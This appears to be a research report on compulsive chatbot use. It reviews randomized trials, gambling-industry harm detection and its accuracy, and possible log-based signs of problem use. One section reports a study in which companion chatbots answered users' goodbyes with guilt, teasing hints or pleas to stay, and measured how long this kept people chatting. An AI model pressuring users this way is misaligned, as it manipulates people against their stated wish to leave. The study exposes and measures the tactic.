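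The comparison between voice and text is also less reliable than it looks. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, voice users were less dependent than text users. But voice users generally chatted for longer. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for a text user, while someone who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes was typical. Comparing people with equal usage undoes part of the randomization, and could make text look worse even if it had no effect on dependence.

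People assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot and with less problematic use. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional topics made people rely on the chatbot more than political topics did. The two trials may disagree because they compared personal topics with different things. People who choose their own topics can use a chatbot for whatever they find most rewarding, and few people would find a daily debate about government policy as rewarding.

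On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly during the trial. Fang and colleagues note that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might have caused either change.

### Assigning people to start or stop

Other trials have compared a chatbot with something else, and their results are less worrying than the correlations with heavy use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later. A habit isn't an addiction, but the result suggests that people may keep doing almost any pleasant activity after a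 researcher gets them started.

The benefits look modest too. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each session with a companion during a week of daily use, but loneliness also fell gradually in the control group. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Participants who texted another student became less lonely, but those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

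A few weeks of use may still change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial with the same design as the MIT and OpenAI one, in which assigned conversations with AI shifted people's preferences toward AI for emotional support. Together with the results of Kirk and colleagues, this suggests that people can come to want AI support even when they did not choose to try it.

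The best trial of stopping AI use, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block access. People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

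The trial found no sign of a general withdrawal syndrome. Emotional state did not differ significantly between the groups, although withdrawal should have made it worse in the group that stopped for longer. Of the 263 people in that group who completed the final survey, 81 percent had avoided AI for the whole two weeks.

But this is weak evidence about companion users. Among participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded many people who most feared being without it. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent), perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6.

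Two weeks after the trial, people in the two-week group reported using AI less than the others did. But records from the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in messages or time. Either this smaller sample was too small to detect a real reduction, or people overestimated how much they had cut down. The amount of time people had spent on AI each day before the trial made no difference to how much stopping reduced their loneliness, but people who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more.

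### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion chatbots put pressure on users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or attempts to restrain the user.

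Manipulative replies were most common on PolyBuzz (59 percent) and Talkie (57 percent), followed by Replika (31 percent), Character.AI (26.5 percent) and Chai (13.5 percent). Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The widely quoted average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent. Because the conversations were short, the results show that the apps produce these replies even for users who haven't formed a bond.

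To test whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk with a companion chatbot built for the experiment for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

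| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
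| Says that it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. De Freitas and colleagues say that such replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was very small. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four short messages. Participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying a little longer didn't necessarily go against their wishes.

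Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at one more thing, and anger led some people to send more messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75 percent of these users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed briefly to be polite. A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that the hint increased people's curiosity but not their enjoyment. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

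This looks a little like "wanting" without "liking", but brief curiosity about an unfinished sentence is very different from a lasting change in motivation. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, probably because participants had only just met the chatbot. It might have more effect on someone like the teenager on Reddit who felt guilty about abandoning the characters on Character.AI.

The most effective reply, which teased users with something they hadn't heard yet, was the only one that didn't increase their intention to stop using the app or their other complaints about it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid begging and threats, but not to avoid teasing. None of these experiments measured whether people came back the next day or whether repeated pressure made it harder for them to cut down.

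### What short trials can show about a rare disorder

A four-week trial of the general public will usually miss a serious problem that affects few people, though it can detect small changes that affect many. Suppose 0.5 percent of people with a distant chatbot developed a disorder, and a warm one doubled the risk to 1 percent. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with each kind, so they would expect four cases with the distant chatbot and eight with the warm one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Even if nobody among the 800 with a warm chatbot had developed a disorder, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, or nearly 4,000 people per million users.

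As in the trials of social media breaks, averages can hide such cases. If warm chatbots made 1 percent of people worse by a full standard deviation, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the trial's margin of error of 0.05 for emotional health. The trial therefore rules out a substantial average effect of warmth over four weeks, but not severe harm to a small minority. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts such a minority, because it holds that only some people are vulnerable to sensitization.

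The trials included few of the people most likely to be at risk. In the four-week trial, only about 80 participants (4 percent) had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support before they joined. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 72 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

Loss of control is also hard to observe in these trials. Researchers told participants when to chat and paid them for taking part, so continued use showed cooperation rather than an inability to stop. The trials also couldn't show whether participants would repeatedly try and fail to cut down. WHO's definition of gaming disorder normally requires a pattern lasting twelve months, so a four-week trial could at most detect early signs of something similar. Researchers have yet to show that the changes Kirk and colleagues measured are such signs. To do so, they would need to check whether people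 in the "dependency" group were more likely to develop problems later.

A recent review of the wider evidence reached a similar conclusion. It found that 12 studies show people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but do not show a distinct behavioral addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

Longer studies also have weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to lower well-being, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the app, and only 439 participants (37 percent) answered the second survey. People in serious trouble and people who had lost interest may have been especially likely to drop out. Of those who replied, 108 no longer used chatbots.

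## How do gambling companies detect harm from account records, and how accurately?

Gambling companies can identify players who are more likely than others to have a problem, but in published studies, half or more of the players flagged did not have one. Online gambling is still the closest precedent for finding compulsive use in logs. Unlike the data from the chatbot trials, gambling account records cover every customer and continue for months or years. An online casino records when each customer deposits money, places a bet or changes a spending limit. At least 11 European countries have laws or principles on companies' duty to detect and respond to harmful gambling (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025, *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*).

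### What British companies must look for

Companies that offer online gambling in Britain need a license from the Gambling Commission, the national regulator. Under code 3.4.3 of the license conditions, most of these companies must monitor each customer from the moment the account opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), revised in 2023, gives examples of each.

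| Indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | Spending a lot compared with other customers, or with what the person can afford |
| Patterns of spend | Binges, growing deposits, large deposits on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Longer sessions, gambling late at night |
| Gambling behavior | Chasing losses, betting erratically, choosing riskier products |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, frequent complaints about not winning, hints of not coping |
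| Use of gambling management tools | Changing deposit limits, taking repeated time-outs, setting limits too high to matter |
| Account indicators | Failed deposits, several payment methods, regularly leaving winnings in the account |

The management tools include self-exclusion, in which a player asks the company to block them for a chosen period. A player who keeps raising a limit or returning after a time-out may be trying and failing to cut down. The experts on gaming disorder rated failed attempts to cut down among the most important signs.

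The Gambling Commission doesn't set values for any of the seven indicators. It says that one indicator can be strong by itself, a behavior can count because it is unusually pronounced, and several milder indicators can add up to a strong one. Each company defines "strong" in its own procedures. When the commission consulted on the guidance, one respondent asked it to specify values for time and spending, while others wanted less detail so that companies could experiment.

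Companies have not always used this freedom well. The Gambling Commission notes that many relied mainly or solely on deposit or loss thresholds, often set far above what most people can spend on leisure. Some customers lost more than they could afford before anyone noticed.

### From a pop-up to a closed account

A company must match its response to the number and strength of the indicators. The commission describes five levels:

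1. **Early:** pop-ups or emails about management tools, information about the customer's spending, or a temporary limit while the company makes checks.
2. **Medium:** a phone call, details of support services, and less direct marketing.
3. **Medium-strong:** requiring the customer to set a spending limit, or showing them fewer products.
4. **Strong:** setting a limit or time-out for the customer, and stopping direct marketing and new bonus offers.
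5. **Very strong:** ending the relationship.

Companies don't have to go through the levels in order. If a new customer shows serious signs of harm just after registering, the company should take strong action immediately. It must also respond automatically to strong indicators, for example by blocking further deposits, because staff may not read an alert until the next day. Customers can contest an automated decision that significantly affects them, and staff must then review it.

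Afterwards, the company has to check whether the customer's gambling changed and act more forcefully if it did not. The commission also recommends, but does not require, giving a sample of customers a problem gambling questionnaire from time to time. Without the questionnaire, a company can't tell whether customers recovered or just moved to a competitor.

### A minimum number of contacts

Companies must also check that the share of customers they contact is at least as high as the problem gambling rate for their products. The Gambling Commission's *The importance of interacting with customers* gives rates of 8.5 percent for online slots, casino games and bingo, 3.7 percent for betting with an online bookmaker, and 10.7 percent for betting exchanges, where customers bet against each other. These rates come from a 2018 health survey in England.

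A company with several products weights the rates by each product's share of revenue. If it earns 60 percent from casino games and 40 percent from ordinary betting, its minimum is 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 3.7, or about 6.6 percent. With 100,000 customers, it would have to contact at least 6,600 of them over a year. The commission expects the real figure to be higher, since companies should also reach people who are at risk but don't yet have a serious problem.

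Harris Hagan, a law firm with gambling clients, has an interest in disputing the survey, but it correctly objects that the survey doesn't isolate the rate for each activity, because many people who take part in one also take part in others. Someone whose only problem is with slot machines, but who sometimes uses a betting exchange, raises the rate for both.

A larger weakness is that the minimum sets how many customers a company must contact, but not which ones. A casino that picked 8.5 percent of its customers at random would meet the minimum but reach only about 8.5 percent of those with a problem. The mildest actions on the list also count as contacts, so a company could probably meet much of its minimum with automated messages. The rule can help identify a system that flags almost nobody, but meeting the minimum doesn't show that a system works.

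### The European standard

In November 2025, Europe's standards body published a voluntary standard known as EN 18144, the European Committee for Standardization's *Online gambling* (2025). It defines nine markers of harm, meaning measurable patterns of behavior that can help to identify players at risk:

- the amount staked
- the speed of play
- deposits
- cancelled withdrawals
- contact that the player starts
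- time spent gambling
- the gambling products used
- the use of responsible gambling tools
- losses

Most of these overlap with the British indicators. A cancelled withdrawal is a request to take money out that the player reverses before it goes through, which usually leaves the money available for betting.

Under the standard, companies should compare each player both with other players and with their own past. For example, if one player has deposited €400 a week for years and another has suddenly gone from €50 to €400, comparing them with other players this week would not distinguish them. Only the second player's deposits have changed, which under the standard is a possible sign of losing control. Companies still need to compare players with each other, because someone who has gambled harmfully since opening the account has no healthier period on record.

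Companies must also combine the markers, using either a points system or a machine-learning model. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes an earlier points system from the Senet Group, a British industry body. It gave each player 0 to 3 points on each of nine markers, such as making 20 or more deposits in 28 days, or making a deposit 2.5 times the player's six-month average. A total of 8 out of 27 triggered an intervention. A player with one point on each of eight markers would trigger one, even though none of the eight was worrying by itself.

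EN 18144 sets no thresholds, on the grounds that any limit will produce false positives. Some people who bet large sums are rich, and some who suddenly bet more have had a pay rise. But a company that acts on a score still has to choose the score at which it acts, and the standard leaves that choice to the company or its regulator.

Even the length of a session depends on how a session is defined. Under EN 18144, a session ends when five minutes pass without a bet, while Auer and Griffiths allow 15 minutes. If someone bets at 8:00, 8:04 and 8:12, the first rule gives two sessions and the second gives one. A marker such as deposits per session also depends on the rule, so a company can't simply copy a threshold from a study that used a different one.

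### How researchers measure accuracy

To test a detection system, researchers compare its flags with a reference measure, an independent judgment of who has a problem. Sensitivity is the share of affected people the system flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the system flags more people in both groups.

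Many studies summarize this trade-off with the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of unaffected people flagged, at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen affected person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

A company deciding how to treat a flagged customer needs to know the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common the problem is as well as on the system, so a system with a good AUC can still have low precision.

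### Predicting answers to a questionnaire

The usual reference measure is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions scored from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more indicates probable problem gambling. Auer and Griffiths (2022) obtained the answers and betting records of 1,287 players at a European online casino. Suspiciously many had answered "almost always" to every question, so the researchers removed players who had rushed through the questions. Of the remaining 945 players, 248 (26 percent) scored 8 or more.

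They trained two machine-learning models on 80 percent of the players and tested them on the rest. The better model had an AUC of 0.729. It relied on factors including age, deposits, losses, the number of gambling days and breaks from play. Total use would have been a poor guide, as the averages for the 30 days before players answered the questionnaire show.

| 30 days before the questionnaire | Problem gamblers | Other players |
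|---|---|---|
| Total amount bet | €3,253 | €7,032 |
| Days with gambling | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Deposits per session | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Loss per session | €43 | €0.06 |
| Took a break through self-exclusion | 46% | 12% |

Problem gamblers bet less than half as much as other players and played on fewer days. Auer and Griffiths think this is because many had blocked themselves from playing for part of the month. When they played, they lost more and deposited money more often. A system that flagged only the heaviest users would have missed many problem gamblers.

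The players had found the questionnaire themselves in the casino's responsible gambling section, so they were probably more worried about their gambling than most customers. That would inflate the 26 percent. It may also make the breaks look like a better marker than they are, since players worried enough to take a test may also be worried enough to take a break, while those who don't recognize their problem would do neither.

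Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, repeated the analysis on a North American site that also offers lotteries, bingo and sports betting. They excluded people who played only the lottery and modeled the other 963 players, 17 percent of whom were problem gamblers. The best model had a higher AUC than before, at 0.789, but only 23 percent of the players it flagged were problem gamblers, and it flagged only 52 percent of the problem gamblers.

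The published percentages imply a test group of 193 players, including 29 problem gamblers. The model flagged 65 people, of whom 15 were problem gamblers. Its accuracy was 67 percent, but flagging nobody would have been 85 percent accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when most people are unaffected. Another model, with an AUC of 0.776, flagged only 11 people, including three of the 29 problem gamblers. Two models with nearly the same AUC can therefore give very different results at the thresholds their users choose.

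The results were worse for the most serious cases. Auer and Griffiths looked separately at problem gamblers who answered "almost always" when asked how often they felt they had a problem, or how often gambling harmed their health or finances. The best-known figures for this group are a sensitivity of 60 percent and a precision of 5 percent, but these percentages imply that the test group included only five such people. The model identified three of them and wrongly flagged about 60 others.

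The University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* found that account data predicted problem gambling about as well among Australian sports and race bettors. Heirene and colleagues surveyed 1,470 customers of two betting sites. Their models correctly identified 65 to 76 percent of the problem gamblers and 71 to 84 percent of the other customers. Between a third and a half of the customers flagged were problem gamblers. Six months of records worked no better than 30 days, so a company wouldn't need to wait long before using such a model.

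Asking customers two questions improved detection much more than collecting more data. The AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.850 when the researchers added how satisfied customers were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had. Most of the improvement came from satisfaction, which account records don't measure.

A Quebec study of 9,145 people by Murch and colleagues reported the highest AUC, 0.84, among the models that made predictions without survey answers. Auer and Griffiths suspect that the sample included many easy cases, because anyone who had placed a single bet in the past year could take part, and it is fairly easy to tell a problem gambler from someone who has barely gambled. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* reports that the approach remained effective and stable when the researchers later tested it on 11,258 people recruited in 2022.

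Models also detect severe problems much better than developing ones, which seriously limits their use for early intervention. Auer and Griffiths describe a French study by Perrot and colleagues in which a model for poker, sports betting and horse race betting correctly identified 85 percent of problem gamblers but only 12 percent of those at moderate risk. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and found that most models detected harm that had already happened, and that forecasts usually covered only the next day.

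### Predicting who will block themselves

Other researchers use self-exclusion as the reference measure, because companies already record it for every customer. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 25,720 customers of three companies in Austria, Germany, Poland, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. It used their behavior from late 2020 to predict who would self-exclude in January 2021. In that month, 414 of them (1.6 percent) did so.

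The simplest approach would be to flag everyone who had self-excluded in the previous 30 days. Those players were about eight times as likely as others to self-exclude in January, but there were only 204 of them, and 26 did so. The rule has a specificity of 99.3 percent but a sensitivity of just 6 percent, because it misses 388 of the 414 players who self-excluded that month.

Hopfgartner and colleagues did better with models that combined several behaviors. They trained each model on five countries and tested it on the sixth, and the best AUC for each country ranged from 0.668 in Spain to 0.787 in Austria. Players were more likely to self-exclude if they often changed their limits, had self-excluded before, used many payment methods or played many types of games. More deposits per session also predicted self-exclusion in some countries.

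In five of the six countries, the amounts that players bet, lost or deposited did not significantly improve the predictions once the researchers had accounted for these behaviors. This is encouraging for products whose users don't bet, such as chatbots, although several of the useful behaviors still involve payments. The exception was Sweden, where 40 percent of the top 0.5 percent of depositors self-excluded, but the study included only 877 Swedish players, so that was about two people in a group of about five.

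Auer and Griffiths (2026) also conclude that data on money doesn't improve the detection of harm once data on behavior is included, but their evidence is weaker. Their larger regression model fit the data worse than the smaller one, which suggests a problem with the calculation, because adding variables normally can't worsen the fit to the same data.

Self-exclusion is an imperfect reference measure because many people with gambling problems never use it, and some people without problems do. Auer and Griffiths cite a study of 7,732 self-excluded customers. Among those who chose a six-month exclusion, half had opened their accounts less than a week earlier, and about a fifth had gambled for less than a day. Some may have recognized a danger early, and others may simply have disliked the site.

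How often people self-exclude also depends on the company. In Hopfgartner and colleagues' data, the rate ranged from 1.1 percent in Germany to 6.2 percent in Spain, possibly because some companies promote the tool more. A model trained on self-exclusion may therefore identify people who use safety tools and miss those who are in trouble but not looking for help. Players may hide or exaggerate their problems on questionnaires, and neither questionnaires nor self-exclusion records can replace a clinical interview.

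### Why most flags are wrong

When a problem is rare, most flags are false even if the detection system is fairly accurate. Suppose a company has 10,000 users, 2 percent of whom are affected. Its system has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, which is better than most of the results above. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any product.

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
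|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system finds 140 of the 200 affected users, but it also flags 10 percent of the 9,800 others, or 980 users, so only 140 of its 1,120 flags are correct. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a user is affected from 2 percent to 12.5 percent, but most flagged users are unaffected.

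The same system's flags would be correct far more often in a typical study. If 26 percent of the users were affected, as in Auer and Griffiths's casino sample, the system would produce 1,820 correct flags and 740 false ones, a precision of 71 percent. Published precision figures therefore can't be applied to a company's whole customer base, where problems are usually rarer than among people who volunteer for a gambling questionnaire. Marionneau and colleagues found that only three of the 18 relevant studies used a summary measure that takes precision into account.

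A higher threshold would make each flag more likely to be correct but would miss more people. If sensitivity fell to 30 percent and specificity rose to 99 percent, the company would make 60 correct flags and 98 false ones. About 38 percent of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 140 of the 200 affected users. Auer and Griffiths point out that a company has to decide which kind of error it prefers.

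### Mild and severe interventions

Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on how the company responds. With seven false flags for every correct one, an intervention is worthwhile only if it helps an affected user more than seven times as much as it harms an unaffected one. A message showing how much someone has spent this month could easily meet that condition, since most people can ignore it in a few seconds. But if messages are too frequent, the people who need them may ignore them too. The Gambling Commission advises companies to test different wordings, and notes that messages that make customers think can work better than ones that feel like nagging.

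Closing accounts is much harder to justify from a flag alone. In the example, it would shut out 980 unaffected people to stop 140 affected ones. A mistaken closure is also likely to do more harm on a service that someone relies on for company than at a casino. The University of Sydney summary recommends using flags to offer proportionate support, not to label customers as problem gamblers.

Before a severe intervention, a company could add a second check, such as a short questionnaire or a conversation with trained staff. Suppose this check has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. It would confirm 112 of the 140 correct flags and 98 of the 980 false ones, so 53 percent of the confirmed flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 88 of the 200 affected users. The second check may also work less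 well in practice than in research, because customers have a reason to lie if they know that an honest answer could close their account.

Sometimes a company can't wait for a second check, because a customer who is losing money quickly at three in the morning may have none left by the time someone phones. The company can instead block deposits temporarily and review the account the next day. A customer who isn't being harmed misses one night's gambling, while one who is could be saved from losing a month's pay. Because a block can be reversed, it is easier to justify than closing the account, even if both rely on the same flag.

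### Companies judging their own customers

The companies that decide which customers are at risk also profit from them. Marionneau and colleagues argue that gambling businesses depend on high spenders, who often have gambling problems, so effective harm prevention reduces revenue. A company loses revenue when it restricts an unharmed customer, but keeps earning from a harmed customer it fails to detect. It therefore has a commercial reason to set the threshold too high, the mistake the commission found in its casework.

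Outsiders can rarely check how gambling companies detect harm or how accurately they do it. Marionneau and colleagues found 11 detection systems built by gambling companies or their suppliers, but the public descriptions gave little information about their data or methods. One supplier let its clients customize which behavior counted as problematic. Another offered a system that could use the same customer categories for safety interventions, promotions and retention.

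Some evidence suggests that such systems flag too few people, but it is less clear than critics imply. McAuliffe and colleagues tested the Senet Group's points system on two groups of sports bettors. Marionneau and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of bettors ever exceeded a threshold, which would be remarkably few, but Auer and Griffiths report that fewer than 1 percent did so on an average day. A system that flags 0.5 percent of customers each day could reach a large share of them over a year. Only the share who ever exceeded a threshold can fairly be compared with yearly rates of problem gambling.

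The evidence that companies have failed to act on what they knew is more direct. The Gambling Commission describes a customer who mentioned a recent bereavement and said they were struggling with their gambling. The company continued to offer them bonuses. A more accurate model would not have helped this customer, who had already told the company about the problem. The Commission also reports cases in which companies correctly identified harm but responded too slowly to stop it getting worse. In one enforcement decision, it found that a company lacked effective processes for identifying harm, acting on it and evaluating the results.

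Academic research is not fully independent of the industry either. Of the 31 studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed, five had declared direct industry funding and 12 others had reported industry connections. Auer and Hopfgartner both list neccton, a supplier of player-tracking software, as an affiliation. This doesn't invalidate their results, some of which reflect poorly on detection models. However, only four of the 31 studies made their data available, and researchers usually need a company's permission to use its records.

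Marionneau and colleagues would prefer an independent authority to run a single detection system covering all gambling companies. The authority would have no revenue to protect and could follow a player who loses money on five sites but looks unremarkable on each. It would also hold a detailed record of every gambler's behavior, which many people would reasonably object to. If such a system isn't possible, Marionneau and colleagues want regulators to at least specify what companies must measure, the thresholds at which they must act and how their compliance will be checked.

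## Which signs could be measured in chatbot logs?

A provider's logs could reveal several signs of compulsive chatbot use, but the signs that are easiest to measure, such as hours of use and escalation, are mostly the weakest evidence of it. Damage to a person's job or marriage is harder to measure because it happens outside the app. The most useful evidence in logs is probably that a user repeatedly tries and fails to cut down, for example by setting a daily limit and then removing it. Researchers don't appear to have checked these measures against clinical interviews with companion users, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the evidence from gambling, gaming and chatbots.

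| Sign | Possible log measure | Innocent explanation | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Weekly time compared with the user's own average in earlier months | A new feature, a school holiday | Weak |
| Lost sleep | A shrinking nightly gap between messages | Insomnia, a new baby | Weak alone, moderate if it lasts for weeks |
| Failed attempts to stop | Deleting the account and returning, several times | A new phone, second thoughts about privacy | Fairly strong if repeated |
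| Failed attempts to cut down | Removing a self-set limit just as it takes effect | A limit that was too strict | Fairly strong if repeated |
| Withdrawal | Repeated attempts to connect during an outage, and unusually heavy use afterwards | An unfinished task | Weak |
| Difficulty leaving | Many messages after the user says goodbye | Politeness, a question from the chatbot | Weak |
| Chasing a better reply | Regenerating replies that the user has already rated highly | Editing a story | Weak |
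| Financial harm | Rising spending, several purchases in an hour, failed payments | A higher income, an expired card | Weak to moderate |
| Loss of control, in the user's own words | Messages about being unable to stop | Fiction, jokes, talk about another habit | Strong if sincere |
| Harm, in the user's own words | Messages about lost sleep or neglected people | Fiction, or a problem with another cause | Strong if sincere and the chatbot is the cause |

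### Limits, deletions and late nights

The timing of a limit change helps explain why the user made it. If someone with a limit of an hour a day raises it to 90 minutes on a Sunday morning, they probably found it too strict. If they remove it on Monday night with two minutes left, restore it on Tuesday morning and remove it again that evening, they are breaking their own rule. Frequent limit changes helped predict self-exclusion among gamblers. But this measure works only if the app offers limits, and only for people who already want to cut down, so a lack of limit changes doesn't show that a user is in control.

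Deletions are harder to track because the provider can link a new account to a deleted one only by keeping an email address or device number that the user may have expected it to erase. An option to pause an account for a chosen period, like self-exclusion for gamblers, would record the same kind of attempt to stop without requiring the provider to keep data from deleted accounts.

The longest gap between messages each day is a better indicator of sleep than the number of messages after midnight. Someone who writes at 1:30 a.m. and again at 5:30 a.m. slept for at most four hours between those messages. A night-shift worker who chats at 3 a.m. will still have a long gap during the day. If a user's longest gap shrinks from nine hours to five and stays there for weeks, they are probably sleeping less. The logs can't show whether using the chatbot is causing the sleep loss or the user is chatting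 because they already can't sleep.

A measure of escalation should take its baseline after the first few weeks of use, because everyone who keeps using an app has escalated from zero. Even then, it will miss anyone whose use was heavy from the start, as it does with gamblers.

What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how much they use it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 adults a year after an experiment on social and emotional AI use. People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI tended to report more problematic use at the follow-up. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties explained more of that link than frequency of use did. According to the paper, a provider could use logs to infer both how often people use AI and whether they use it to manage feelings and difficulties.

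However, Suh and colleagues relied on self-reports. Their questionnaire on problematic use asks about turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety, so it overlaps with emotional use. They also left out its question about failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey asked something similar. The result is a reason to look at what people use chatbots for, but it doesn't show that emotional use leads to lost control.

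Outages are useful for studying withdrawal because they interrupt everyone's use at once, whether or not they meant to stop. A provider could compare each person's use in the days after an outage with their normal use, to see whether heavy users do more than make up for the missed time. But a log can't show how an outage felt. One young user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) had a panic attack after waking to find the site down, and the provider's records might contain only a failed connection. Most outages also end too soon to test for withdrawal that lasts for days.

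The remaining behavioral measures have more specific weaknesses. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people often stayed after saying goodbye because the chatbot had pressed them to, so staying is better evidence about the product than about the user. Users may regenerate replies because they are careful writers or because the model is bad. Spending is uninformative under a flat monthly subscription, which costs the same for ten minutes of use a day as for ten hours.

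Several signs together are more convincing than any one of them, but a provider shouldn't simply count them, because they may share a cause. A week of insomnia, for example, can produce late messages, longer sessions and higher total use in someone who isn't addicted. If a user already chats late at night, repeatedly removing a usage limit is stronger additional evidence than longer hours, because insomnia alone doesn't explain it.

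### Where a session ends

Time limits and break reminders often depend on the length of a session. As in gambling, that length depends on how long a gap must be to end the session. Suppose a user sends messages at 22:00, 22:03, 22:15 and 22:17. If a gap of more than five minutes ends a session, the user had two sessions, of three minutes and two minutes. If only a gap of more than thirty minutes ends it, the user had one 17-minute session. A reminder set for 15 minutes would appear only under the thirty-minute rule.

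The choice can also change which users appear to be heavy users. Instead of measuring sessions, evaluators can add up the gaps between a user's messages in a day, counting any gap over a set maximum as that maximum. With a five-minute maximum, the four messages above come to 3 + 5 + 2, or 10 minutes. The table applies each method to three invented users.

| User | Longest session, five-minute rule | Longest session, thirty-minute rule | Daily total, gaps capped at five minutes | Daily total, gaps capped at two minutes |
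|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every 2 minutes from 20:00 to 21:00 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Writes every 10 minutes from 20:00 to 23:00 | 0 minutes | 180 minutes | 90 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Writes every 25 minutes from 9:00 to 17:20 | 0 minutes | 500 minutes | 100 minutes | 40 minutes |

With a limit of one hour per session, the five-minute rule flags only the fast writer, while the thirty-minute rule flags all three. The person who writes every ten minutes may be absorbed in long replies for three hours or watching television. The person who writes every 25 minutes probably has the chatbot open while working and is unlikely to be using it for the full eight hours. Capping the gaps reduces the extremes, but the result still depends on the cap, since all three users reach an hour with one cap and only the fast writer does with the other.

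A provider could estimate how long people use the app more accurately by recording when it is on the screen, although people sometimes put a phone down with the app still open. The provider should at least report what share of users would reach its limit under other reasonable rules for counting that time. If the share changes from 2 percent to 20 percent, whether users reach the limit depends more on the counting rule than on their behavior.

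Session length may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' sense of dependence on AI chatbots was associated with how often they used them, not with longer sessions. Like session length, the number of sessions depends on the gap rule, but the number of days someone used the chatbot does not.

### What happens outside the app

Logs can't show most of the harm that distinguishes a disorder from heavy use. A provider doesn't know that a user missed a deadline, stopped seeing friends or ignored a child at dinner unless the user mentions it. The provider also can't tell whether an evening with the chatbot replaced an evening with friends or an evening alone.

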